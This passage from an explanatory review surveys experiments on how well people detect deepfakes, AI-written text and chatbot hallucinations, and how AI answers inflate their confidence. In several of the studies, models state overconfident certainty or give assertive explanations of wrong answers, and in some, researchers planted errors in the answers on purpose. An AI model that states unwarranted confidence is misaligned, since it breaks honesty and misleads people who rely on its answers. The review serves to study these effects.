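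Participants called 67.4% of the videos real, although they knew that only half were. Together with the accuracy figure, this implies that they accepted about 75% of the real videos and 60% of the deepfakes, a d' of roughly 0.4. Köbis and colleagues attribute this bias to a rule of thumb that seeing is believing. The bias barely lowered participants' accuracy, since someone with the same d' and no bias would have been right about 58% of the time, but that person would have accepted only about 42% of the deepfakes.

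Somoray and Miller ran a similar experiment with 454 volunteers, many of them recruited through Reddit and Facebook. Each watched 20 ten-second videos. Half were deepfakes of a kind that earlier research had classed as difficult or very difficult to detect. On average, participants labelled 60.7% correctly, or about 12 of the 20, and individual scores ranged from 5 to 19. They showed no bias towards answering "real".

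After each video, participants rated their confidence on a scale from 50, "as confident as flipping a coin", to 100. At the end, they guessed how many of the 20 they had got right. On average, they were overconfident about individual videos, but they tended to underestimate their total score.

The scales probably explain part of this contradiction. With accuracy near 61%, a rating on a scale that starts at 50 can be at most 11 points too low but up to 39 points too high, so careless or noisy ratings raise the average. A guess at the total number correct can go down to zero. Someone who guesses 8 out of 20 is saying they did worse than chance, as did the French students who used the bottom half of their slider.

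The scales don't explain why participants in the earlier experiment overestimated their totals, even though both experiments used videos from the public Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. If expectations shape people's guesses at their scores, as Moore and Healy propose, people who had heard a lot about undetectable deepfakes might guess too low. Neither experiment tested this.

A newer experiment measured people's confidence after they had been told the correct answers. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos and told them after each judgment whether the video was real. Participants then judged the same 40 videos again and gave a single rating of their confidence in their judgments. The researchers repeated the procedure with another 40 videos.

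| | FakeAVCeleb videos | Deepfake Detection Challenge videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first viewing | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, both viewings | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| Mean confidence | 77.6% | 76.7% |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Participants were about 12 points overconfident on the first collection and 13 on the second, although they could have estimated their scores by keeping count of the feedback. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, because someone who reports 78% confidence in their judgments is not necessarily claiming to have got 78% right.

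People's confidence correlated modestly with their accuracy on one collection and hardly at all on the other. This difference is harder to explain, because the same people answered the same question about the same number of videos in each collection. With 110 people, each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so chance may account for some of the difference. People also always saw the Deepfake Detection Challenge videos second, when they may have been tired.

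### Which judgments to trust

*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) compared confidence with accuracy one judgment at a time. Participants judged 20 faces and rated their confidence in each judgment. The researchers measured how well confidence tracked accuracy using gamma, which compares pairs of judgments and runs from −1 to 1. Among people who had received no help, gamma averaged 0.06. When one of these people was surer of one judgment than of another, and only one of the two was right, it was the surer one about 53% of the time. More confident people were also no more accurate overall (the correlation was 0.04). Gamma was a little higher, at 0.13 to 0.21, in groups that had seen example fakes or read advice.

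Ivory and colleagues tested each participant on both faces and voices. The voices were 20 recordings of real speakers and 20 clones made with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, and participants could play each voice only once. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d' | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
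| Type-2 ROC area | 0.59 | 0.48 |

People were far worse at judging voices than faces but felt just as confident. Their average confidence on one task explained 66% of the variation in their confidence on the other, while their skill on one explained only 2% of the variation in skill on the other. People who felt confident about faces tended to feel confident about voices too, but were hardly more likely to be good at judging them. Noise exaggerates the contrast, because 40 judgments give a fairly steady average of someone's confidence but only a rough estimate of their skill (d'). Still, these confidence ratings look much like the general confidence that Banerjee and colleagues measured with blurred pictures.

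Participants had some insight into their judgments of faces and none into their judgments of voices, as measured by the type-2 ROC area, where 0.5 means no insight. Ivory and colleagues suggest that insight may be specific to one kind of material. A simpler explanation is that the faces were easier, which by itself raises this measure. An unbiased ideal observer would score about 0.64 on the faces (d' = 0.85) and about 0.53 on the voices (d' = 0.20). Participants fell short of the ideal by about 0.05 on both tasks, so they may have been equally good at monitoring their own judgments on each.

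People's confidence was probably of no practical use for deciding which voices to believe. Ivory and colleagues report an area of 0.48, which would mean that people were slightly surer of their wrong judgments of voices than of their right ones. But they also report average confidence of 3.83 for right judgments and 3.74 for wrong ones. Both differences are tiny, and they point in opposite directions.

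### Equally sure of real videos and deepfakes

People are also about as confident when judging deepfakes as when judging real videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 each judged two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but their average confidence was almost identical, at 3.57 and 3.56 out of 5. Their confidence matched their accuracy less closely for deepfakes, with a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for real videos.

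The size of these errors means little, because the researchers calculated them for each person from only two videos of each kind. A person can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on two videos, so someone who was justifiably 75% sure of both would still show an error of at least 0.25. The difference between real videos and deepfakes is more meaningful, though it reflects the lower accuracy on deepfakes more than any special failure of self-knowledge. Viewers don't know which kind of video they are watching, only which answer they gave. Participants were right 74% of the 416 times they said "real" and 77% of the 364 times they said "fake", so they had no strong reason to be less sure of one answer than of the other.

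This near-equality depends on half of the videos being fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, use Bayes' rule to describe what a viewer should conclude after deciding that a video is fake:

P(fake, given a "fake" verdict) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)A),

where p is the chance that a video is fake before anyone watches it, D is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and A is the share of real videos that the viewer calls fake. At first viewing of the FakeAVCeleb videos, the participants of Hashmi and colleagues called 51% of the fakes and 24% of the real videos fake. With half of the videos fake, a "fake" verdict from them was right 68% of the time. If they were just as good at the task on a website where 5% of videos were fake, a "fake" verdict would be right only 10% of the time. Someone who took a well-calibrated 68% from the laboratory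 to that website would be badly overconfident every time they called a video fake.

Outside experiments, nobody tells viewers how many fakes to expect or, usually, to look for them. Lewis and colleagues showed some of their 1,093 British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise without mentioning deepfakes. When one clip was a deepfake, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% when all five were authentic.

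The researchers warned another group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one clip. About two in five of those who selected a single clip chose the right one, twice the rate expected by chance, so people weren't simply guessing. But their confidence in their ability to detect deepfakes was unrelated to whether they succeeded. This was a crude test, because each person had only one deepfake to find and either found it or didn't. It could easily have missed a weak relationship, though the result does count against a strong one.

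### How much depends on the fakes

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published up to December 2023 but did not pool the results because the studies were too different. The smallest had 19 participants and the largest 11,088. Some used a single deepfake, while others used as many as 100 pairs of fake and authentic clips. Accuracy varied greatly depending on which collection the videos came from and how the researchers measured success.

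Even among studies of video alone, accuracy ranges from 58% to 89%, according to Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. They also describe an experiment in which people caught 71% of "easy" deepfakes but only 25% of "very difficult" ones. A viewer who was 75% sure every time would have been overconfident by 4 percentage points on the easy deepfakes and by 50 on the very difficult ones.

People's confidence barely changes with the material they are judging. It was almost the same for faces and voices, for real videos and deepfakes, and for the two collections that Hashmi and colleagues used. When accuracy varies but confidence does not, the overconfidence a study reports depends mainly on how hard its fakes were to spot. The finding that people do not adjust their confidence to the difficulty is more likely to hold for other fakes than any one study's measure of overconfidence, and it matters more because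 fakes keep changing.

A further complication with the 89% is how Groh and colleagues measured accuracy. They asked participants how sure they were that a video was a deepfake, then turned the answer into an accuracy score. Someone who was 82% sure and right scored 0.82, and someone who was 82% sure and wrong scored 0.18. This reasonably rewards people for being sure when they are right, but because the score already includes confidence, comparing it with confidence can't show whether people were overconfident.

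### AI-written text

Most people have been poor at recognising machine-written text for some time. In 2022, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested people in Germany, China and the United States on AI-made portraits, audio and news articles. The Decoder, a news site, reports that most of the 2,609 people analysed mistook the AI's work for a human's, in every country and for every kind of media. People had just as much trouble recognising GPT-3's tweets and machine-written school essays.

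Some readers, however, are very good at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had people read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five people who frequently used chatbots for writing, but had no special training, voted on every article, and the majority was wrong about only one.

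That figure is the accuracy of a vote, in which four readers can outweigh one reader's mistake, so a single frequent user can't use it to decide how far to trust their own judgment. High accuracy also doesn't show that frequent users know how good they are. Feeling comfortable with technology is a poor guide to this ability, judging by the young adults in the Yale poll. How often someone writes with a chatbot may be a better guide than how skilled they feel, because they can report it without judging their own ability.

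This expertise can also go out of date. The frequent users relied heavily on words that AI systems overuse, and those words may change from one model to the next. People who keep using chatbots may notice the change, but someone who stopped a year ago could still be looking for the old words and feel just as sure.

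## Can people tell which chatbot answers are false?

Many chatbot users think they can tell when an answer is false. Most of the ChatGPT users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of that group recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content.

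However, people can only report the errors they noticed. One participant who wasn't sure whether they had encountered any wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which answers are false.

### Readers compared with the model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people who read a language model's answers can tell how uncertain the model is. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. They treated the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the "model confidence". For short trivia answers, they asked the model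 whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model confidence.

They then had the model write an explanation of its answer. They showed 122 people in the United States the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the probability, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Each person rated 40 answers. In the researchers' made-up example of the method, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's estimate is 95%.

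The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their areas under the ROC curve, which here measure how well ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ECE | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
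| Readers' ECE | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| Model's ROC area | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers' ROC area | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

For a model, the ROC area measures how well its confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. For the readers, it measures the more basic ability to tell correct answers from false ones, since a reader who gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct is in effect calling it false. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the readers' areas correspond to a d' between 0.3 and 0.4, about the same as for people watching deepfakes in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues. The models' areas correspond to a d' of about 1.

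The calibration gap nearly disappears for the short answers, even though readers did not judge them well. GPT-4o's probabilities were somewhat too low, while readers' ratings were more often too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of an error, so the two have similar scores.

The choice of questions explains some of the readers' overconfidence. To get an even spread of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that the models were likely to get wrong. GPT-4o, a smaller version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the chosen ones. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone. But PaLM2, a Google model, was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people reading its answers had the largest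 calibration error.

The explanations may also have been more assertive than ordinary chatbot replies, because the researchers gave the model its own answer and told it to explain why it had chosen that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens without such instructions, because once a model has written an answer, the text most likely to follow supports that answer.

Most of these readers knew little about the subjects. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. People who thought they would do well on a topic were hardly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (a ROC area of 0.600 against 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance). This counts against the idea that feeling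 familiar with a subject is enough to judge answers about it. It is weaker evidence about real experts, since the typical participant expected to get between 30% and 45% of the questions right, and guessing would get 25%.

### Longer explanations and stated doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Answers with no explanation were only about nine words long, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

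People gave higher ratings to answers with more certain wording and to longer explanations, though the extra length did not help them tell true answers from false ones. The ROC area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so readers often saw "I am sure" on answers with a low probability.

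The researchers then discarded some ratings to work out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" answers only if the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" answers only if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" answers only if it was above 0.75.

| With matched wording | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
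| Readers' ECE | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Remaining calibration gap | 0.046 | 0.071 | −0.030 |
| Readers' ROC area | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Remaining discrimination gap | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.092 |

Both gaps narrowed for every model. On the short answers, readers then had a smaller calibration error than the model, perhaps because their tendency to guess high offset the model's low probabilities.

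These figures look slightly better than they should because the researchers picked the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ROC area was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. In another experiment, the model rewrote its original explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

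Readers were following a phrase that now gave them information about the model's probabilities. They had no way to check the phrase, and they had not learned to spot errors. Matched wording also did not improve the answers they chose for themselves, since a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to know a better one.

### What matched wording requires of a model

The method requires access to the model's probabilities and two runs of the model, one to produce the answer and its probability and one to write an explanation in the right tone. Most importantly, the probabilities have to be informative. In a multiple-choice question, the probability is easy to interpret because a single letter carries the whole answer, which isn't true of a long answer. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) averaged the probabilities of all the word fragments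 in computer programs that models had written. The average was typically above 0.90 for both working and failing programs. The two averages differed by about 0.01 on one set of coding problems, and on another set some models had higher averages for the failing programs.

Asking a model to state its confidence avoids the need for probabilities, but the replies can be nearly useless. The model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gave an average confidence of 0.93 when it was right and 0.84 when it was wrong. Training raised the correlation between its stated confidence and its success rate on a question from 0.18 to 0.52. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models without such training answered questions about radiology reports, and the highest correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.124. Grok, one of the models, rated its confidence 10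 out of 10 on 69% of its answers.

Wording that matches the model's internal confidence can also mislead people if that confidence is wrong. *MetaFaith* (2025), which presents a method for improving this match, treats it as separate from ordinary calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) and reports that the two can diverge. The benefit to readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study depended on both, because "not sure" indicated a low probability and low-probability answers were more likely to be wrong.

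### Small fabrications and large ones

The false answers in those experiments were the models' own mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write false answers on purpose so they could vary how false the answers were. For each of 54 questions, they prepared a genuine answer, a minor hallucination with subtle fabrications and a major one with obvious fabrications. When the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination was a "pale violet hue", and the major one was a neon green that space agencies were keeping secret.

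Each of 419 people rated 18 answers from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). For about half of the people, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Average accuracy rating | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more critical of false answers without making them suspicious of true ones. The improvement was small, and even people who saw the warning rated the minor hallucinations slightly above the middle of the scale.

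People in this experiment were not asked how sure they were of their ratings. In a follow-up, *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of each answer and their confidence in that rating, again from 1 to 5. The answers came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Some people saw only the answers, some saw three Google results beside each one, and some ran the search themselves.

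| Accuracy rating / confidence in it | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 / 3.91 | 3.66 / 3.53 | 3.01 / 3.74 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 / 4.09 | 3.37 / 3.57 | 2.65 / 3.68 |
| Own search | 4.16 / 4.32 | 3.42 / 3.73 | 2.63 / 3.90 |

People believed minor hallucinations, which mixed truth with subtle falsehood, more than major ones, but they were less sure of those ratings than of any others. This is mildly encouraging, because viewers of synthetic faces and voices felt equally sure of both, although they were much worse at judging the voices. But without search results, people's confidence was only 0.38 points lower for minor hallucinations than for genuine answers, and on average they still leaned towards calling these hallucinations accurate.

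Search results helped people tell genuine answers from minor hallucinations. Without results, people rated genuine answers 0.32 points higher. The difference grew to 0.62 when the researchers supplied results and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Although about nine in ten searches turned up a correct answer, people still rated minor hallucinations at about 3.4. People who searched for themselves were no less confident about these answers than people who saw no results.

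Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer, but they weren't much better at spotting false ones. They were more critical than other participants only of the major hallucinations.

Better models may also write more convincing falsehoods. Among people who had no help in the two experiments, average ratings of minor hallucinations rose from 3.29 for GPT-3.5 to 3.66 for the later models, and ratings of major ones rose from 2.56 to 3.01. Genuine answers scored 3.98 in both experiments. The researchers gave the models different instructions in each experiment, which may also have contributed to the increases.

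Today's models are much better than the ones tested in these experiments, which made cruder errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries get past users. If so, people would probably be worse at spotting the errors current models still make than they were in these experiments. This is separate from the effect that rarer errors have on measured accuracy.

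### Fluency, speed and reputation

Steyvers and colleagues varied length and stated certainty directly, so there is little doubt that both affect belief. The evidence on fluency is weaker. One ChatGPT user in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* sometimes recognised an error from "a weird way to say it", but a person who relies on clumsy wording to spot errors will miss those that read well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept bad advice, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

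People also use speed to judge confidence. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people watched another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the other seemed, from 0 to 100. Faster choices seemed more confident. The robot also seemed more confident than the person (54 against 46), although the same statistical rules generated both agents' behaviour. The difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and changed only the label, from "another person" to "computer algorithm".

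The task most similar to asking a chatbot a question was a quiz about which of two countries had more people. The algorithm again seemed more confident than the person, but only by 4 points. Observers relied heavily on speed to judge confidence, while whether the answer was right had no significant overall effect on how confident the agent seemed. The response times came from real people, who tend to answer faster when they are sure. A chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and the length of its reply, so judging its confidence by speed may mislead people.

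People don't necessarily believe advice that seems confident, but in another experiment they acted on a similar preference. They made a choice about the images, saw the choice of another person or an algorithm, and could then change their own. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person.

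Colombatto and Fleming attribute the effect to what people already believe about an agent's ability. They showed people one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time, then made the two equally accurate. People still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident (59 versus 55). When the task was to name the emotion on a face, observers gave people and algorithms similar ratings overall. People may therefore trust a chatbot's false answers more if it is usually right.

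However, participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) who saw no special display of the AI's uncertainty were more confident in their own answers (4.25 out of 5) than in the AI's (3.58).

### Experts judging answers in their own field

Experience partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice, at least in reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

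Those suggestions were only categories, with no fluent text that could persuade people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for training when the advice came from a language model, but it included only 20 trainee radiologists, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output.

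Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions that some physicians saw, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers from a model tended to leave physicians' diagnoses unchanged or make them worse. Showing the physicians the model's reasoning did not help, though these estimates are extremely imprecise.

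Doctors can also feel comfortable with AI drafts while missing the errors in them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty ones unedited. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physicians' general opinion that the drafts were safe does not show how sure they were of any particular reply.

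Nahar and colleagues mention lawyers in New York and Texas who faced penalties for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Such incidents, the best-known evidence on lawyers, show that trained people sometimes miss false answers, but we can't tell from them how many false answers these people catch or whether they looked closely at the ones they missed.

Programmers provide a better test of whether experts know when they are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output is right and raises an error if it is not. Half of the assertions were faulty, and the programmers decided whether each one described the program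 correctly.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the faulty ones, a d' of about 0.6. That is roughly what ordinary Americans achieved with news headlines in Assenza and Cardaci's experiment. One program listed the items that two lists had in common. A faulty assertion for it looked right but would reject a correct result if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

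The programmers' confidence in each judgment averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or faulty, and whether they had judged it rightly or wrongly, so it did not help identify the mistakes. With a d' of 0.6, even an ideal observer's confidence would be a weak guide, but the programmers' confidence should still have been somewhat higher when they were right. Years of experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions did not predict accuracy either.

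This seems to conflict with the mammogram results. One possible reason is that a radiologist can diagnose from the scan before considering the AI's suggestion, whereas the programmers had to find a flaw in reasoning that someone else had written. The programmers' timings fit this explanation, since they spent an average of 123 seconds on the faulty assertions they caught and 97 on those they accepted. In a follow-up where ten programmers thought aloud, those who judged an assertion faulty had usually worked through an example on which it failed.

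Even exact plain-English explanations of the assertion did not make the programmers more accurate. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised their average confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25, but their accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% when they had only the code.

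## Does seeing an AI answer make people overrate what they know?

The programmers who judged assertions were checking someone else's work. More often, people see an AI answer while trying to answer their own question. They can adopt the AI's answer, give a different one or admit that they don't know. How sure they are of the answer they give is then the relevant judgment.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

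In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few websites describe such details, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, only some of whom had access to the AI. Everyone was free to suspend judgment, and the researchers counted "I don't know", blank replies and random typing as doing so.

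In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the live model declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used answers they had saved from it. People then declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Neither of these studies measured confidence. The next three measured accuracy as well as suspended judgment, and Study 2 also asked people after each question how confident they were in their answer. In each study, some participants had money at stake. Each table cell gives the figure without AI, then with it.

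| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | not measured |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | not measured |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | not measured |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | not measured |

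In Study 2, average confidence was only 2 points above accuracy for people with no AI and no money at stake, but 66 points above it for people with AI. Wrong answers also rose with AI, from about 55 to 89 in every 100 questions. Roughly half of the extra wrong answers replaced "I don't know", and the other half replaced correct answers.

An accuracy of 10% is close to what someone would score by copying the AI every time. Two of the 18 saved answers (11%) matched the scoring key. One described a cartoon turtle as green, and the key accepted "green". The other described a football uniform as white with blue trim, and the key accepted "white".

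News reports have mixed up these studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* puts the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% next to the rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. The fall is from Study 1b, but the rise is from Study 2, where people without AI declined only 17% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged people to guess.

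### What money changed

Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering makes sense only if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong.

In Study 2, the money had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer. Participants had read the payment rule once, at the start, so in Study 3 the researchers repeated it with every question. People then declined somewhat more often, both without AI (from 32% to 41%) and with it (from 2% to 8%). Money also led people to consult the AI less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on admitting ignorance, but none of the three studies showed any sign of this.

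In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries appear above search results. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. Having money at stake doubled the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answers, from 7% to 14%. They couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so some must have chosen to reject it.

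Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation could also fit their confidence data: people believed the AI. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, and someone that confident should answer under the payment rule even if their standards hadn't changed. Some people without AI may also have left questions blank because remembering a film takes more effort than copying an answer, rather than because they realized they didn't know.

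### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Three experiments with 1,372 participants used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily and a right one that takes more thought. Some participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

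In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the AI's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

Reports often quote the 79.8% as the rate at which people accept wrong AI answers, leaving out that it covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the AI. Over all the puzzles for which the AI had a wrong answer, people consulted it and gave that answer about 42% of the time. The rate also varied between experiments:

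| When people consulted the AI | Gave its right answer | Gave its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave report that, in their pooled data, people accepted the AI's wrong answers in 73.2% of cases. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

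The acceptance rates in the first experiment imply a d' of about 0.6, similar to that of the programmers judging assertions. In the third experiment, d' was about 0.3 for people who received neither payment nor feedback, and 1.2 for people who were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. People can therefore notice more of an AI's errors than they usually do, but the two groups differed in both pay and feedback, so we can't tell which made the difference.

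These rates probably overstate the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting, so the rates include people who would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. A matching answer also doesn't show whether someone worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading the explanation.

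### More confident, and not only when wrong

After the first experiment's puzzles, people rated their overall confidence in their answers, which averaged 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. Shaw and Nave emphasise that confidence rose even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. But accuracy rose too, because right and wrong AI answers were about equally common. People with AI solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than people without it. Overconfidence was therefore about 26 points with AI and 20 without it, a much smaller increase than in the film experiment.

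In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% on the one puzzle they had to solve without it. It was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, although people solved 74.4% of the puzzles when the AI was right and only 37.7% when it was wrong. Still, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of solving the puzzle.

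None of these ratings show whether people overrate their own knowledge, because someone who copies an AI's answer and is 76% confident in it may just trust the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Participants planned events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice from GPT-4 or not. Receiving the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

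The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. The extra detail may have been a fair reason to feel more confident, but it did not mean the plans were complete.

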